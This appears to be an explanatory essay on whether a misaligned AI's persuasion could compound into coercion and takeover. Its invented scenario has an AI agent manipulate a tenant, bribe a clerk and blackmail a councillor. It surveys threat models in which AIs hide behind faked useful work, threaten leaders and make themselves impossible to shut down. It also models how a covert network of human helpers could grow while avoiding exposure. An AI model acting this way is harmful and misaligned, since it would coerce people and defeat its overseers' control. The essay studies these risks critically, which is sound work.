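# From persuasion to coercion: could an AI's small gains in influence compound into power over people?

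## What is the claim that persuasion could grow into coercion?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes. Most accounts involve a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system would start without a body, property or legal standing, so anyone who takes the idea seriously has to explain how it could gain power over people who have all three. In one explanation, the AI starts with only the ability to communicate. It persuades someone to help, uses that help to get money, buys things it could not get through persuasion, and eventually has enough resources to make demands.

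In an invented example, a housing company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, email or a payment account) to answer tenants' letters. This agent has only email, and its training has left it with a goal that nobody at the company intended. Over several months it befriends a retired tenant, who hands over some savings for what sounds like a good cause. Part of the money goes to a clerk at the town hall, who in exchange lets the agent read confidential planning files. One file shows that a councillor has a hidden stake in a building project. The agent writes to the councillor that it will keep the stake secret as long as the councillor votes the way it wants.

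This order of steps, from persuasion through money, bribes, access and compromising information to credible threats, is the *escalation sequence*. *Compounding influence*, growth in which each gain in influence helps to win the next, drives the sequence. The tenant and the clerk are *intermediaries*, people who act for the AI in the world, though in this story neither knows whom they serve. Every step is familiar from ordinary crime, but it is much less clear that each step leads to the next, because the tenant may have little to give, the clerk may report the approach, and the councillor may go to the police.

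### What an AI would have to hold

*Persuasion* means changing what someone does by changing what they believe or want, honestly or dishonestly. *Inducement* does this by offering a reward, and *coercion* by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. A *bribe* is an inducement to betray a duty, so paying the clerk is a bribe but paying a plumber is not. *Blackmail* is coercion by threatening to reveal damaging information.

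To persuade someone, an AI only needs a way to communicate with them. The tenant can believe a moving story from a correspondent who owns nothing. But the clerk won't accept a bribe without actual money, and the councillor has no reason to fear a threat from a correspondent who has never seen the file. Bribes and threats only work if the AI already has *leverage*, which means money, secrets, or the ability to do harm. The escalation sequence is a proposed account of how an AI that starts with only the ability to communicate could gain leverage.

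Bluffing blurs the line a little, because it uses persuasion to make someone believe in leverage that doesn't exist, such as a payment the bluffer can't make or photographs they don't have. Extortionists often do this by email, and some people pay. But a bluff stops working once the target asks for cash up front or for proof. So bluffing might get an AI past one step, but it is a poor basis for the next.

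### Telling a threat from an offer

Inducement and coercion both attach one result to agreeing and another to refusing. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to tell them apart by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if refusing leaves the target worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if refusing leaves the target at the baseline and accepting leaves them better off.

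The clerk who turns down the money keeps the same job and salary, so the bribe is an offer, however corrupt. The councillor who refuses will be exposed, whereas without the agent's letter the file would have stayed in its cabinet. That makes the letter a threat, even if the councillor is guilty and publishing the file would be legal.

Suppose, in a harder case, that the agent sends the clerk well-paid, legitimate evening typing for a year instead of offering a bribe, and the clerk takes on a bigger mortgage. The agent then writes that the work will stop unless the clerk copies a closed file. The clerk loses nothing by refusing if the comparison is with life before the agent turned up, but may lose the house if the comparison is with last month.

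Nozick discussed a similar pair of cases, in which a drug dealer tells a regular customer that the usual supply will continue only if the customer beats somebody up, and a stranger proposes the same terms to an addict whose own supplier has gone. Nozick counted the dealer's proposal as a threat and the stranger's as an offer, because the dealer would normally have supplied the drugs and the stranger would not. By that test, the clerk faces a threat. But as Nozick recognised, "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what people are morally entitled to expect. Nobody owes the clerk a supply of typing, and a firm does not usually coerce a freelancer by ceasing to hire them.

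The first reading seems better here, since the clerk has arranged a life around the income and the agent is exploiting that, though reasonable people could disagree. Either way, the case shows a shortcut in the escalation sequence. The agent has no secret about the clerk and no means of violence, but its payments have made the clerk dependent, and that dependence gives it leverage. An AI with a steady income could in principle reach coercion this way without finding any compromising information, though it would have to keep paying until the person relied on the money.

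### Where the claim comes from

The literature on AI takeover covers every step in the escalation from persuasion to coercion, but rarely in that order. The texts also differ on where the AI's leverage comes from.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early and influential version of the claim in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). In his scenario, an AI far more intelligent than people has worked out how to build molecular machinery but needs human hands for one piece of laboratory work, so it looks online for someone it can pay, blackmail or fool. Any one of these methods working on one person is enough, so nobody has to progress from being fooled to being blackmailed. Yudkowsky doesn't say where the money or the compromising secret would come from. He does describe the general method as chaining capabilities together, as an intruder combines several weak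 flaws in a computer system to gain full control. The escalation sequence applies the same idea to people. Yudkowsky's chain, however, leads to technology, and an AI that had its molecular machines would no longer need blackmail or economic pressure.

Seventeen years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told a longer story along these lines. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that trained it. It gets hold of 2,000 specialised processors through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity. It then spends months befriending isolated people, running scams, bribing researchers, and using generated video to work as a paid remote freelancer. The story contains almost every element of the escalation sequence, but the theft comes before the friendships,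 and an engineered virus finally breaks human resistance.

On the book's website, in *One Extinction Scenario*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a handful of individually plausible choices soon makes any particular path unlikely. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version that would also show how many options an escaped AI would have. Their case rests mainly on the book's earlier, general arguments, as they say in *Why did you pick this setup?*, and on the idea that many routes lead to the same outcome.

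That is a legitimate way to argue for danger in general. It also means that Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't depend on the escalation sequence. If the route through persuasion turned out to be hopeless, they could point to another. Their confidence in the conclusion is also no evidence for this route, which has six steps that must all work. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all six would succeed about one time in four. An AI that could retry a failed step would have better odds, provided the failure had not exposed it.

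The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave persuasion a bigger part in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards what it wants. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

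A threshold that high settles much of the question, because an AI that can out-persuade everybody put together can presumably persuade people to give it money. It doesn't show that an AI only as good as an excellent salesperson could do the same. Even Bostrom's AI gets its money from economic productivity and hacking rather than persuasion, and in his four-phase takeover it has made itself vastly more intelligent before its covert preparations begin. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* suggested that plenty of funds plus human-level manipulation could probably replace superhuman manipulation, at least for getting AI researchers to help. This would require less persuasive skill but more money, so we would need to explain where the AI gets the money.

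The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, made a more basic objection, to the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans an enormous gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such gain, and asked whether a superintelligence's power relative to people might be like an elephant's relative to a mouse. The objection applies with some force to influence over people, because a better argument won't necessarily have a bigger effect if the listener has no money, no authority, or a rule against acting on arguments from strangers.

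In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tried to make the case without superintelligence. He assumed AIs with roughly human abilities and based his argument mainly on how many there could be. If training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is more than a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces.

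Karnofsky's appendix describes how such a population of AIs could avoid being switched off, and it comes closer to the escalation sequence than anything else in this literature. In one variant, the AIs first create "fakery" so that the company hosting them sees only useful work. While hidden this way, they recruit human allies, then try to threaten and control people in key positions until they command serious military resources. They use those resources to set up a headquarters that nobody can easily shut down. Elsewhere in the appendix, the people they threaten include political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.

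In the appendix, Karnofsky does not say what the AIs would threaten a head of government with, or why the target would give in instead of calling the security services. He presents the threats as speculative examples, and he has already assumed that the AIs coordinate with one another, earn money and find holes in computer security, so persuasion is only one of several advantages they have.

Besides manipulation and blackmail, he lists sincere promises as a way for AIs to recruit helpers. The AIs could say that they will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. They need no money to make this offer, but its value depends entirely on how likely the helper thinks they are to win. It would therefore be worth little at the start of an escalation sequence and much more near the end.

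In *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) distinguish soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, from hard power, which works through coercion. Their examples of soft power are companion chatbots, AI-led religions and media campaigns, and for hard power they list violence, threats of violence and threats of economic coercion. They argue, correctly, that deception helps with both, but they don't show how a system would get from one to the other. Their example from war even points the other way, because the decoys and model tanks that Iraq used in the First Gulf War helped a state that already had real tanks.

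Park and colleagues also describe a future in which AI systems already decide how most of the economy's resources are used, and spend some of those resources on lobbying and misleading research to keep and extend their control. Karnofsky's main scenario starts similarly, with AIs working throughout the economy and perhaps operating weapons. In both cases, people have given the AIs this power for ordinary commercial reasons. That may well be a more likely danger than an AI that starts with no power and gains it through persuasion, but it is a different one.

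Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the most explicit order of events. An AI would first plan carefully and acquire resources and skills. It would then gain influence through bribery, hacking and manipulating public opinion, and finally disempower humanity, for instance with engineered bioweapons. Bengio and colleagues call this a rough sketch and think it futile to predict the details. Persuasion matters a great deal in their account, especially where power is concentrated, because an AI that wins over the leader of a strict hierarchy also gains influence over everyone below. A dictator might cooperate in return for technological or political advantages.

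Bengio and colleagues, however, propose computer intrusion as the source of leverage, which Yudkowsky left unexplained in 2008. With internet access and hacking skill, an AI could obtain blackmail material and steal funds, for example from cryptocurrency wallets, then use the money to influence people. Unusually, they also consider how the AI might fail. They point out that some people are hard to persuade, so every attempt risks leaking part of the plan. They suggest the AI could lower the risk per conversation by building trust before asking for anything, or by merely nudging someone who is already hesitating between two choices. Both approaches would slow the process down, which gives other people more time to notice.

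### Three versions of the claim

"Persuasion could grow into coercion" can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The most modest version of the claim is that AI coercion is possible, meaning that an AI system could threaten a person and get its way. Little prevents this. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email may give it somebody's secret on the first day, and researchers have already seen AI models attempt blackmail in staged tests. But such an agent gets its leverage from the access its employer gave it, not from influence it built up itself.

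The most ambitious version of the claim is that the process leads to *decisive power*, enough control over institutions, infrastructure or armed force that people could not take it back. Coercing individuals falls far short of that. Someone who blackmails one councillor controls one vote, has to keep the secret valuable and hidden, and has made an enemy with a strong motive to escape. An AI could also gain decisive power without coercing individuals, through the weapons in Yudkowsky and Soares's story or the delegated control that Park and colleagues describe, so refuting the escalation sequence would not show that AI takeover is impossible.

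The intermediate claim is that an AI could reach coercion *through persuasion alone*. The AI starts with only a channel to people, without stolen funds, hacked mailboxes or authority delegated by an employer. It must then gain enough leverage to make a threat that works on someone who would rather refuse. None of the texts above argues for this directly. In each, the leverage comes from another source: superhuman ability, sheer numbers, delegated control or hacking.

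This version is still the most worth testing, because the answer affects what safeguards have to do. If an AI can gain power through words alone, keeping it away from bank accounts, passwords and weapons only delays it, and any conversation could be a first step. Otherwise, those restrictions protect people even against a very persuasive system. There is also more ordinary evidence about this version than about the others, because confidence tricksters, spies, gangsters and politicians have all tried to turn talk into money and money into a hold over other people, and many left records of how far they got.

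## How would influence compound, and when would it collapse?

Whether an AI could gain power over people through persuasion depends partly on how often each step works, how fast helpers recruit more helpers, how often helpers are caught, and how much damage each discovery does. A few simple models illustrate how these factors interact. Nobody has measured them for an AI, so every number in the models is an assumption chosen to make the pattern easy to see, and the results are not forecasts.

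### One pass through the six steps

If each of the six steps has a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, an AI has about a 12% chance of completing all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

But an AI could try more than once. If it made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰, or about 71%. It would do even better by repeating only the failed step. If the town-hall clerk refuses the bribe, the housing agent can approach another clerk without first finding another generous tenant. With up to three tries per step, each step works about 97% of the time and the whole sequence about 85% of the time. A sceptic who objects that the sequence is long therefore also has to explain why an AI couldn't keep trying.

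One explanation is that failures can raise the alarm. The clerk who refuses may tell a manager, who may start an investigation that ends the project. If no alarm is raised, the AI can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and each failure raises the alarm with probability *a*, then even with unlimited attempts the AI's chance of success is only s / (s + a(1 − s)). That limit is 40% if one failure in five raises the alarm, and 21% if half do. In the first case, ten attempts already give 39%, and further attempts add little because the AI rarely gets to make them.

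The other explanation is that "seven times in ten" could mean either that seven clerks in ten would take the money or that we are 70% confident that bribing clerks by email works at all. In the second case, the ten attempts would all succeed or all fail, because they all depend on whether the method works. If all six numbers were like this, ten attempts would have the same 12% chance of success as one. Most guesses about such steps probably mix the two meanings, so retrying raises the chance above 12%, but not as high as 71%.

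### Growth from one intermediary

A model of a single pass leaves out compounding influence, because the AI is no stronger at step five than at step one. The simplest way to include compounding is to count intermediaries with a *birth-death process*, a model that biologists use for populations whose members multiply and die at random.

Suppose each intermediary brings in *b* others a month on average, perhaps by recommending the AI to a friend or by earning money that pays somebody else. The exposure rate, *d*, is the chance per month that somebody discovers a given intermediary or that the intermediary informs on the network. The number of intermediaries, *N*, changes on average by (*b* − *d*)*N* a month, so it grows exponentially when *b* is above *d* and shrinks when *b* is below it. An intermediary lasts 1/*d* months on average and brings in *b*/*d* others in that time, so the network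 grows only if *b*/*d* is more than one, just as an infection spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person.

Suppose each intermediary recruits 0.5 others per month (b = 0.5) and the network loses a tenth of its intermediaries per month (d = 0.1). An intermediary then lasts ten months on average and brings in five others. The network doubles every 1.7 months and grows from one intermediary to a hundred in just under a year.

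That is the average, but a network of one can easily die of bad luck. Let *q* be the chance that everyone descended (in the recruiting sense) from a single intermediary eventually disappears. Either exposure comes first, with probability d/(b + d), and the line ends at once, or a new recruit comes first, with probability b/(b + d). In that case there are two lines, and both must die out, which has probability q². So

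q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b, and the correct one is d/b when b is greater than d. With the numbers above, a network that starts with one person dies out 20% of the time. A network that starts with three people dies out only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), because three separate lines all have to die out.

Ordinary bad luck therefore gives the most protection in the early months, and gives much more if b is only slightly above d. With b = 0.12 and d = 0.1, a single intermediary's line dies out 83% of the time, and a surviving one takes almost three years to double. Even after a line dies out, an AI that can still write to strangers can start again with someone new, unless one of the exposures has led somebody back to the AI.

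### When one exposure brings down the rest

In the growth model, losing one intermediary doesn't harm the others. In practice, the clerk might hand over the emails, an investigator might trace them to the housing company's agent, and the company might switch the agent off. Let *c* be the chance that one exposure destroys the whole network in this way.

A network of N intermediaries suffers dN exposures a month on average, so its risk of total collapse is c·d·N per month. If S is the probability that it has survived so far, then S falls at the rate c·d·N·S, and solving that equation gives

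S = exp(−c·d × ∫N dt)

The integral adds up all the months that all the intermediaries have spent at risk. If the network grows at its average rate from N₀ to N, so that N = N₀·exp((b − d)t), the integral equals (N − N₀)/(b − d), and

S = exp(−c·d·(N − N₀)/(b − d))

The quantity d(N − N₀)/(b − d) is the number of intermediaries the network loses before reaching its target. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, it loses about 25 people in growing from 1 to 100, and it has to survive each loss. The table gives the chance of success for several assumed values, all starting from one intermediary.

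| Recruits per month (b) | Exposure rate (d) | Chance that an exposure unravels everything (c) | Target | Exposures on the way | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 25 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 500 | 125 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 11 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 100 | 66 | 4% |

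The formula leaves out the risk of dying out at the start. Including it lowers the 29% to about 24%.

Raising the exposure rate, d, helps stop such a network in two ways, because more exposures also slow its growth. Doubling d cuts the chance of reaching 100 from 29% to 4%, while doubling c cuts it to 8%. Lowering b, for example by making it harder for the AI to pay people, works as well as raising d. Halving b also cuts the chance to 4%, because only the ratio of b to d matters.

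The value of c depends on how much each intermediary knows and whether anyone connects one case with another. If a town hall quietly dismisses a corrupt clerk, c stays close to zero, but if it passes the clerk's emails to the AI's developer, c rises. An AI is more vulnerable than a gang leader in that its developer may be able to switch it off. But it also has an advantage, because it can present a different invented person to every intermediary, so the clerk's emails may reveal nothing further. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

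Bengio and colleagues suggested that an AI could reduce its risk by building trust before asking for anything. The formula implies that going slowly improves the network's chance of reaching 100 only if it lowers exposure (d) by a larger factor than recruitment (b). If it halves both, the network takes twice as long to reach 100 but has the same chance of getting there. If it halves only b, the chance drops to 4%. With b = 0.25 and d = 0.02, the chance would be 65%.

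The number of people the AI needs may matter more than any of this. At the table's first set of rates, the AI has an even chance of reaching about 56 intermediaries, so a plan that needs twenty well-placed people would usually survive, and one that needs five hundred almost never would. That favours the shortcut Bengio and colleagues pointed to, winning over the leader of a strict hierarchy.

These results all assume that c and d stay the same as the network grows, which is the weakest assumption in the model. A larger network gives investigators more cases to connect, so c might rise. But the network might also come to include the investigators. If its growing influence lowers c in proportion to its size, the monthly risk of collapse is no higher with a hundred intermediaries than with one, and the chance of reaching 100 is 94% instead of 29%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether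 influence protects the network from exposure, and how early that protection starts.

### How long can a large group keep a secret?

The closest thing to a measurement of these rates comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) estimated how long groups of different sizes could keep a secret, to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes's model assumes that any leak by any member exposes the secret, so c is 1. If each member has a chance *p* per year of leaking, the chance that at least one of N members leaks in a year is Φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. After t years, the secret is out with probability 1 − exp(−Φt).

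Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The last was a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI. For each, Grimes used the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by then. PRISM (30,000 people, six years) and Tuskegee (6,700 people, 25 years) both gave a p of about 4 in a million per year. The FBI case (500 people, six years) gave about 245 in a million.

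Grimes then used the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within four years. To keep the risk below 5%, a group could have at most about 2,500 members for five years of secrecy, about 1,250 for ten years, and 125 for a century.

Leak rates this low would probably still expose a vast hoax, but exposure would hardly slow an AI down if its helpers kept quiet as reliably as the staff of these agencies apparently did. In the collapse model, c·d was 0.005 per intermediary per month, or about 6% a year. Grimes's highest estimate is roughly 245 times lower. With that figure in the formula, the network would reach 100 intermediaries more than 99% of the time.

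Critics have given several reasons to distrust the estimates. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for groups of constant size on groups whose members were dying off. The resulting curves showed the chance of having been found out rising for decades and then falling, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. Grimes published a fix within weeks. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) explains that when a group changes in size, the yearly risk has to be added up over time, which is also how the collapse model works. The error did not affect the results for groups of constant size.

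Other commenters in the thread complained that nobody could get a general value of p from three cases, one of which differed from the others by a factor of more than 50. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to apply them to other cases.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objected that Grimes could only sample secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many have not. This bias makes p too high. The blog Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compared the problem to believing that all toupees look bad because the good ones go unnoticed. Hagen also objected that Grimes had counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew the secret, which makes p too low. In the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 people but mentions that only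 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis. Using 28 raises p about eighteenfold, and the largest group that could keep its five-year risk of exposure below 5% falls from about 42 people to two.

Hagen also took up the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in what they exposed. Snowden was a contractor who found out about the surveillance, and the FBI's Frederic Whitehurst uncovered fraud by colleagues. So p reflects how often someone nearby notices and objects, rather than how often participants confess, and it depends on who is nearby.

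The history of these cases also suggests that a leak doesn't always end a plot. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997 to superiors, who ignored them. Hagen cites a related point by another philosopher, David Coady, that a plot can be exposed without failing, because many plots need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. An AI's network would be a plot of this kind, since it would no longer need secrecy once it was too strong to dismantle.

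We therefore can't use Grimes's numbers to estimate c or d for an AI. The people in those cases had salaries, careers and, in some of them, legal duties of secrecy, and many presumably thought their work was legitimate. A clerk who has taken money from a stranger has much less reason to stay loyal, though perhaps more reason to be afraid. Grimes also remarks that successful conspiracies probably stay secret more because they are small than because their members are unusually discreet. That point does apply to an AI, and the collapse model supports it.

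### Growth by honest trade

An AI could avoid most of this risk if it had nothing to hide. One argument for compounding influence involves no bribes, secrets or threats, and treats persuasion as a kind of market making. In finance, a market maker is a dealer who is always ready to buy and sell shares, and who profits from the small difference between the two prices. Buyers and sellers accept the difference because they can trade when they like. Similarly, a persuader can find out what people want and arrange deals that leave everyone better off, while keeping some of the benefit.

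The housing company's agent is well placed for this because it reads every tenant's letters. It knows that a family on the fourth floor wants a garden, that a widow with a garden would rather live in the next block near her sister, and that a student in that block doesn't mind stairs. It arranges a three-way swap without misleading anyone. All three households are pleased, and they are more likely to tell the agent what they want next time. The number of combinations it can try grows faster than the number of tenants it knows, from 45 possible pairs among ten tenants to 4,950 among a hundred.

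The main historical example is Lyndon Johnson's career in the US Senate, as described in Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became leader of the Senate Democrats in 1953, the job carried a lot of blame and almost no formal authority, and his two predecessors had both lost their seats. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had places they did not especially want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them. This got senators assignments they valued more, and they knew they owed them to Johnson.

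Johnson went on to learn which senators needed campaign money, which needed a bill to pass, and which only needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many of them disliked or distrusted him but dealt with him anyway. On this account, Johnson gained his power through these trades and did not need it to start making them.

In the collapse model, open and honest trades correspond to a d close to zero. A senator who told a journalist about a committee swap would have caused no scandal. An AI that grew through such trades could lose people's interest, but it would rarely have to survive being exposed. Each person would also have a good reason to accept the next deal, even if they disliked how powerful the AI was becoming, because by refusing they would lose the whole benefit of the deal and barely slow the AI down.

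This is the best argument that influence compounds, and it also shows how influence could become coercion. A senator who relied on Johnson's favours had to consider what would happen if they stopped, much like the clerk who took out a bigger mortgage on the strength of a year's evening work. Johnson was also known for the "treatment", in which he badgered, flattered and threatened colleagues at close range. He may have needed it even when the deals were good, because he couldn't reward or punish every vote and the badgering showed senators which ones he really cared about. If so, refusing him had consequences, and senators were responding to a mixture of inducement and coercion.

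The case is less helpful on how an AI could start. Johnson was already a senator, with access to Texas money, and he dealt with fewer than a hundred colleagues who had to meet him every week. His influence was also tied to the job. In January 1961, when he was about to become vice-president, he tried to keep chairing the Democratic senators' meetings, but dropped the idea after enough of them objected. An AI agent would have a similar problem, because it trades on behalf of an employer. Tenants pleased with their new flats may credit the housing company, and the company can replace the agent with another that reads the same letters.

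A misaligned AI might tell the truth about every swap, but it would still have to keep quiet about why it was arranging them. Its influence could collapse if that secret came out, although no tenant would be in a position to reveal it.

### Diminishing returns and rivals

Both the recruiting network and the honest broker grow exponentially only if each unit of influence keeps producing new influence at the same rate, which seems unlikely to last. An AI would presumably approach the most willing people first and find later ones harder to win over. A broker would also make the best trades first. Once all the senators have the committees they want, no trades are left until somebody retires or loses an election.

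Suppose influence I starts at 1 and grows at a rate of g·I^α per month, where g is 0.4. If α is 1, growth is exponential, and influence reaches 100 after 11.5 months and 10,000 after 23. If α is 0.5, returns diminish, and influence takes 45 months to reach 100 and 41 years to reach 10,000. If α is 1.5, influence reaches 100 in four and a half months and becomes infinite in five, so something outside the model has to stop it. For a broker, α is probably above 1 early on, because there are many possible pairs among its clients, but it probably falls later because the supply of good trades and willing people is limited.

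Diminishing returns do more harm to a network that has something to hide. If it grows with α at 0.5 and keeps the same collapse risk of 0.005 per intermediary per month, its chance of reaching 100 is about one in 4,000, compared with 29% for exponential growth, because its members spend much longer at risk. The danger continues after growth stops. A network that stays at 80 people by replacing each loss still has eight exposures a month at d = 0.1, and with c at 0.05 it has about an even chance of collapsing within two months. It would have to turn its influence into something more secure before it stopped growing.

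Persuasive skill may also have diminishing returns. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues formally that the computation needed to find persuasive messages is a key reason persuasion is hard. An AI can use more computation than a person can, so this would slow it down without stopping it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, suggested that human evolution has long rewarded skill at persuasion but not at mathematics, so there might be less room to exceed human ability in persuasion than in mathematics. The commenter wasn't sure of this, and AI systems have since out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*. Still, persuading people better than an expert does doesn't raise α, since there may be no more willing people to find.

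Rivals could also limit an AI's influence. Another commenter under the essay described power over people as close to a zero-sum game, in which everyone who wants it competes with everyone else. If AI makes many people more persuasive, more of them may compete, and power might become more evenly spread. Competing brokers would also have to accept smaller shares of each deal, as competing market makers do. When an AI offers the clerk a deal, the clerk might also have an AI assistant that compares offers and checks who is behind them.

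This protection is stronger when the rivals are evenly matched. A system that finds slightly better trades can use the proceeds to gain more contacts and information, and then find even better trades. Small advantages could grow until one broker dominates. This requires α to stay at or above 1 for the leader, because followers tend to catch up when returns diminish.

### Is there an efficient market for power?

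*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a disagreement between its author and a friend, who thought that the market for power is mostly efficient. In economics, a market is efficient if prices already reflect what people know, so nobody can expect to find easy profits. By the same reasoning, ambitious people have spent thousands of years looking for easy ways to gain power, so if there were one, somebody would probably have used it already, and others would have learned to block it.

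The friend added that society is reactive. People notice odd events, compare notes and push back, whereas an operating system can be fine one minute and under an intruder's control the next. This answers Yudkowsky's comparison with an intruder who chains small flaws together. In the collapse model, b falls and d rises as the network grows if society is reactive.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that people have beaten this market before. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each came to control a state, and an AI could choose a promising human proxy and help that person do the same. Even if dictators never have complete control because other people constrain them, the essay argues that they have had enough to order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

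A better objection is that such people were lucky. Many others wanted power as badly, and we remember the ones who were helped by a well-timed war or depression. According to the essay, luck can't be the whole explanation, because dictators have so often been unusually ambitious and calculating, and because Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years before carrying them out. An AI could also wait for a crisis, or help to cause one. It could spread the risk by backing many proxies and putting more effort into those who made progress.

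This reply shows that the market for power isn't perfectly efficient, but it is much weaker evidence that a newcomer could beat that market on purpose. Backing many proxies is the political version of making ten attempts, and it works well only if the failures stay quiet. If one failed conspirator tells the police about an unusually well-informed adviser, all the other proxies become less likely to succeed. Waiting is also risky. Lenin could pursue the same aims after years of exile, but developers replace AI models often, so the plans of a model that waits ten years for a crisis may have to survive several changes of model. Even a proxy who wins control of a country can stop taking the AI's advice.

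But the efficient-market argument also has a gap, because markets are efficient only with respect to the abilities of those already trading in them. Societies have had a long time to adapt to charming and ambitious people, but very little time to adapt to something that can hold a million separate conversations and remember all of them. There might still be an opening that no human could have used. The essay's example is the head of an AI company. Someone who won over that person might gain access to software that runs almost everywhere and a way to reach hundreds of millions of users. That would get around the problem of numbers, though most of the leverage would again come from a position that people had already created.

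Even an effective response may come late. If the network in the growth model doubles every 1.7 months and people take six months to respond after it reaches ten intermediaries, it will have about 110 by the time they act. If b = 0.12 and d = 0.1, it would have only eleven or twelve after the same delay.

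## How much money and help can persuasion raise by itself?

In the growth models, the AI already had one intermediary. To recruit one, an AI has to persuade somebody to give it money or do something for it, and the size of that first gain limits what it can try next. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations, but in most of the experiments they measured only people's opinions, which people can change without giving up money or time.

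### Changing what people think

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of experiments. Each of the 76,977 participants, all UK adults, talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the AI, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

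The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling a model to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than either. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and then always sent that reply. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points.

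Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which suggests that the housing company's agent might gain little by tailoring its words to each tenant. But the researchers assigned people to models at random, whereas an AI looking for money could use the same information to choose whom to approach. Finding a lonely tenant with savings may matter much more than tailoring the words.

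The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. So an AI trying to win people over would have little to gain by lying about checkable facts, though it might get many of them wrong because it makes so many claims.

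AI now persuades people better than trained debaters and fundraisers do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy questions. Clark reported the study in *Import AI 462*. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the questions. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

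| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
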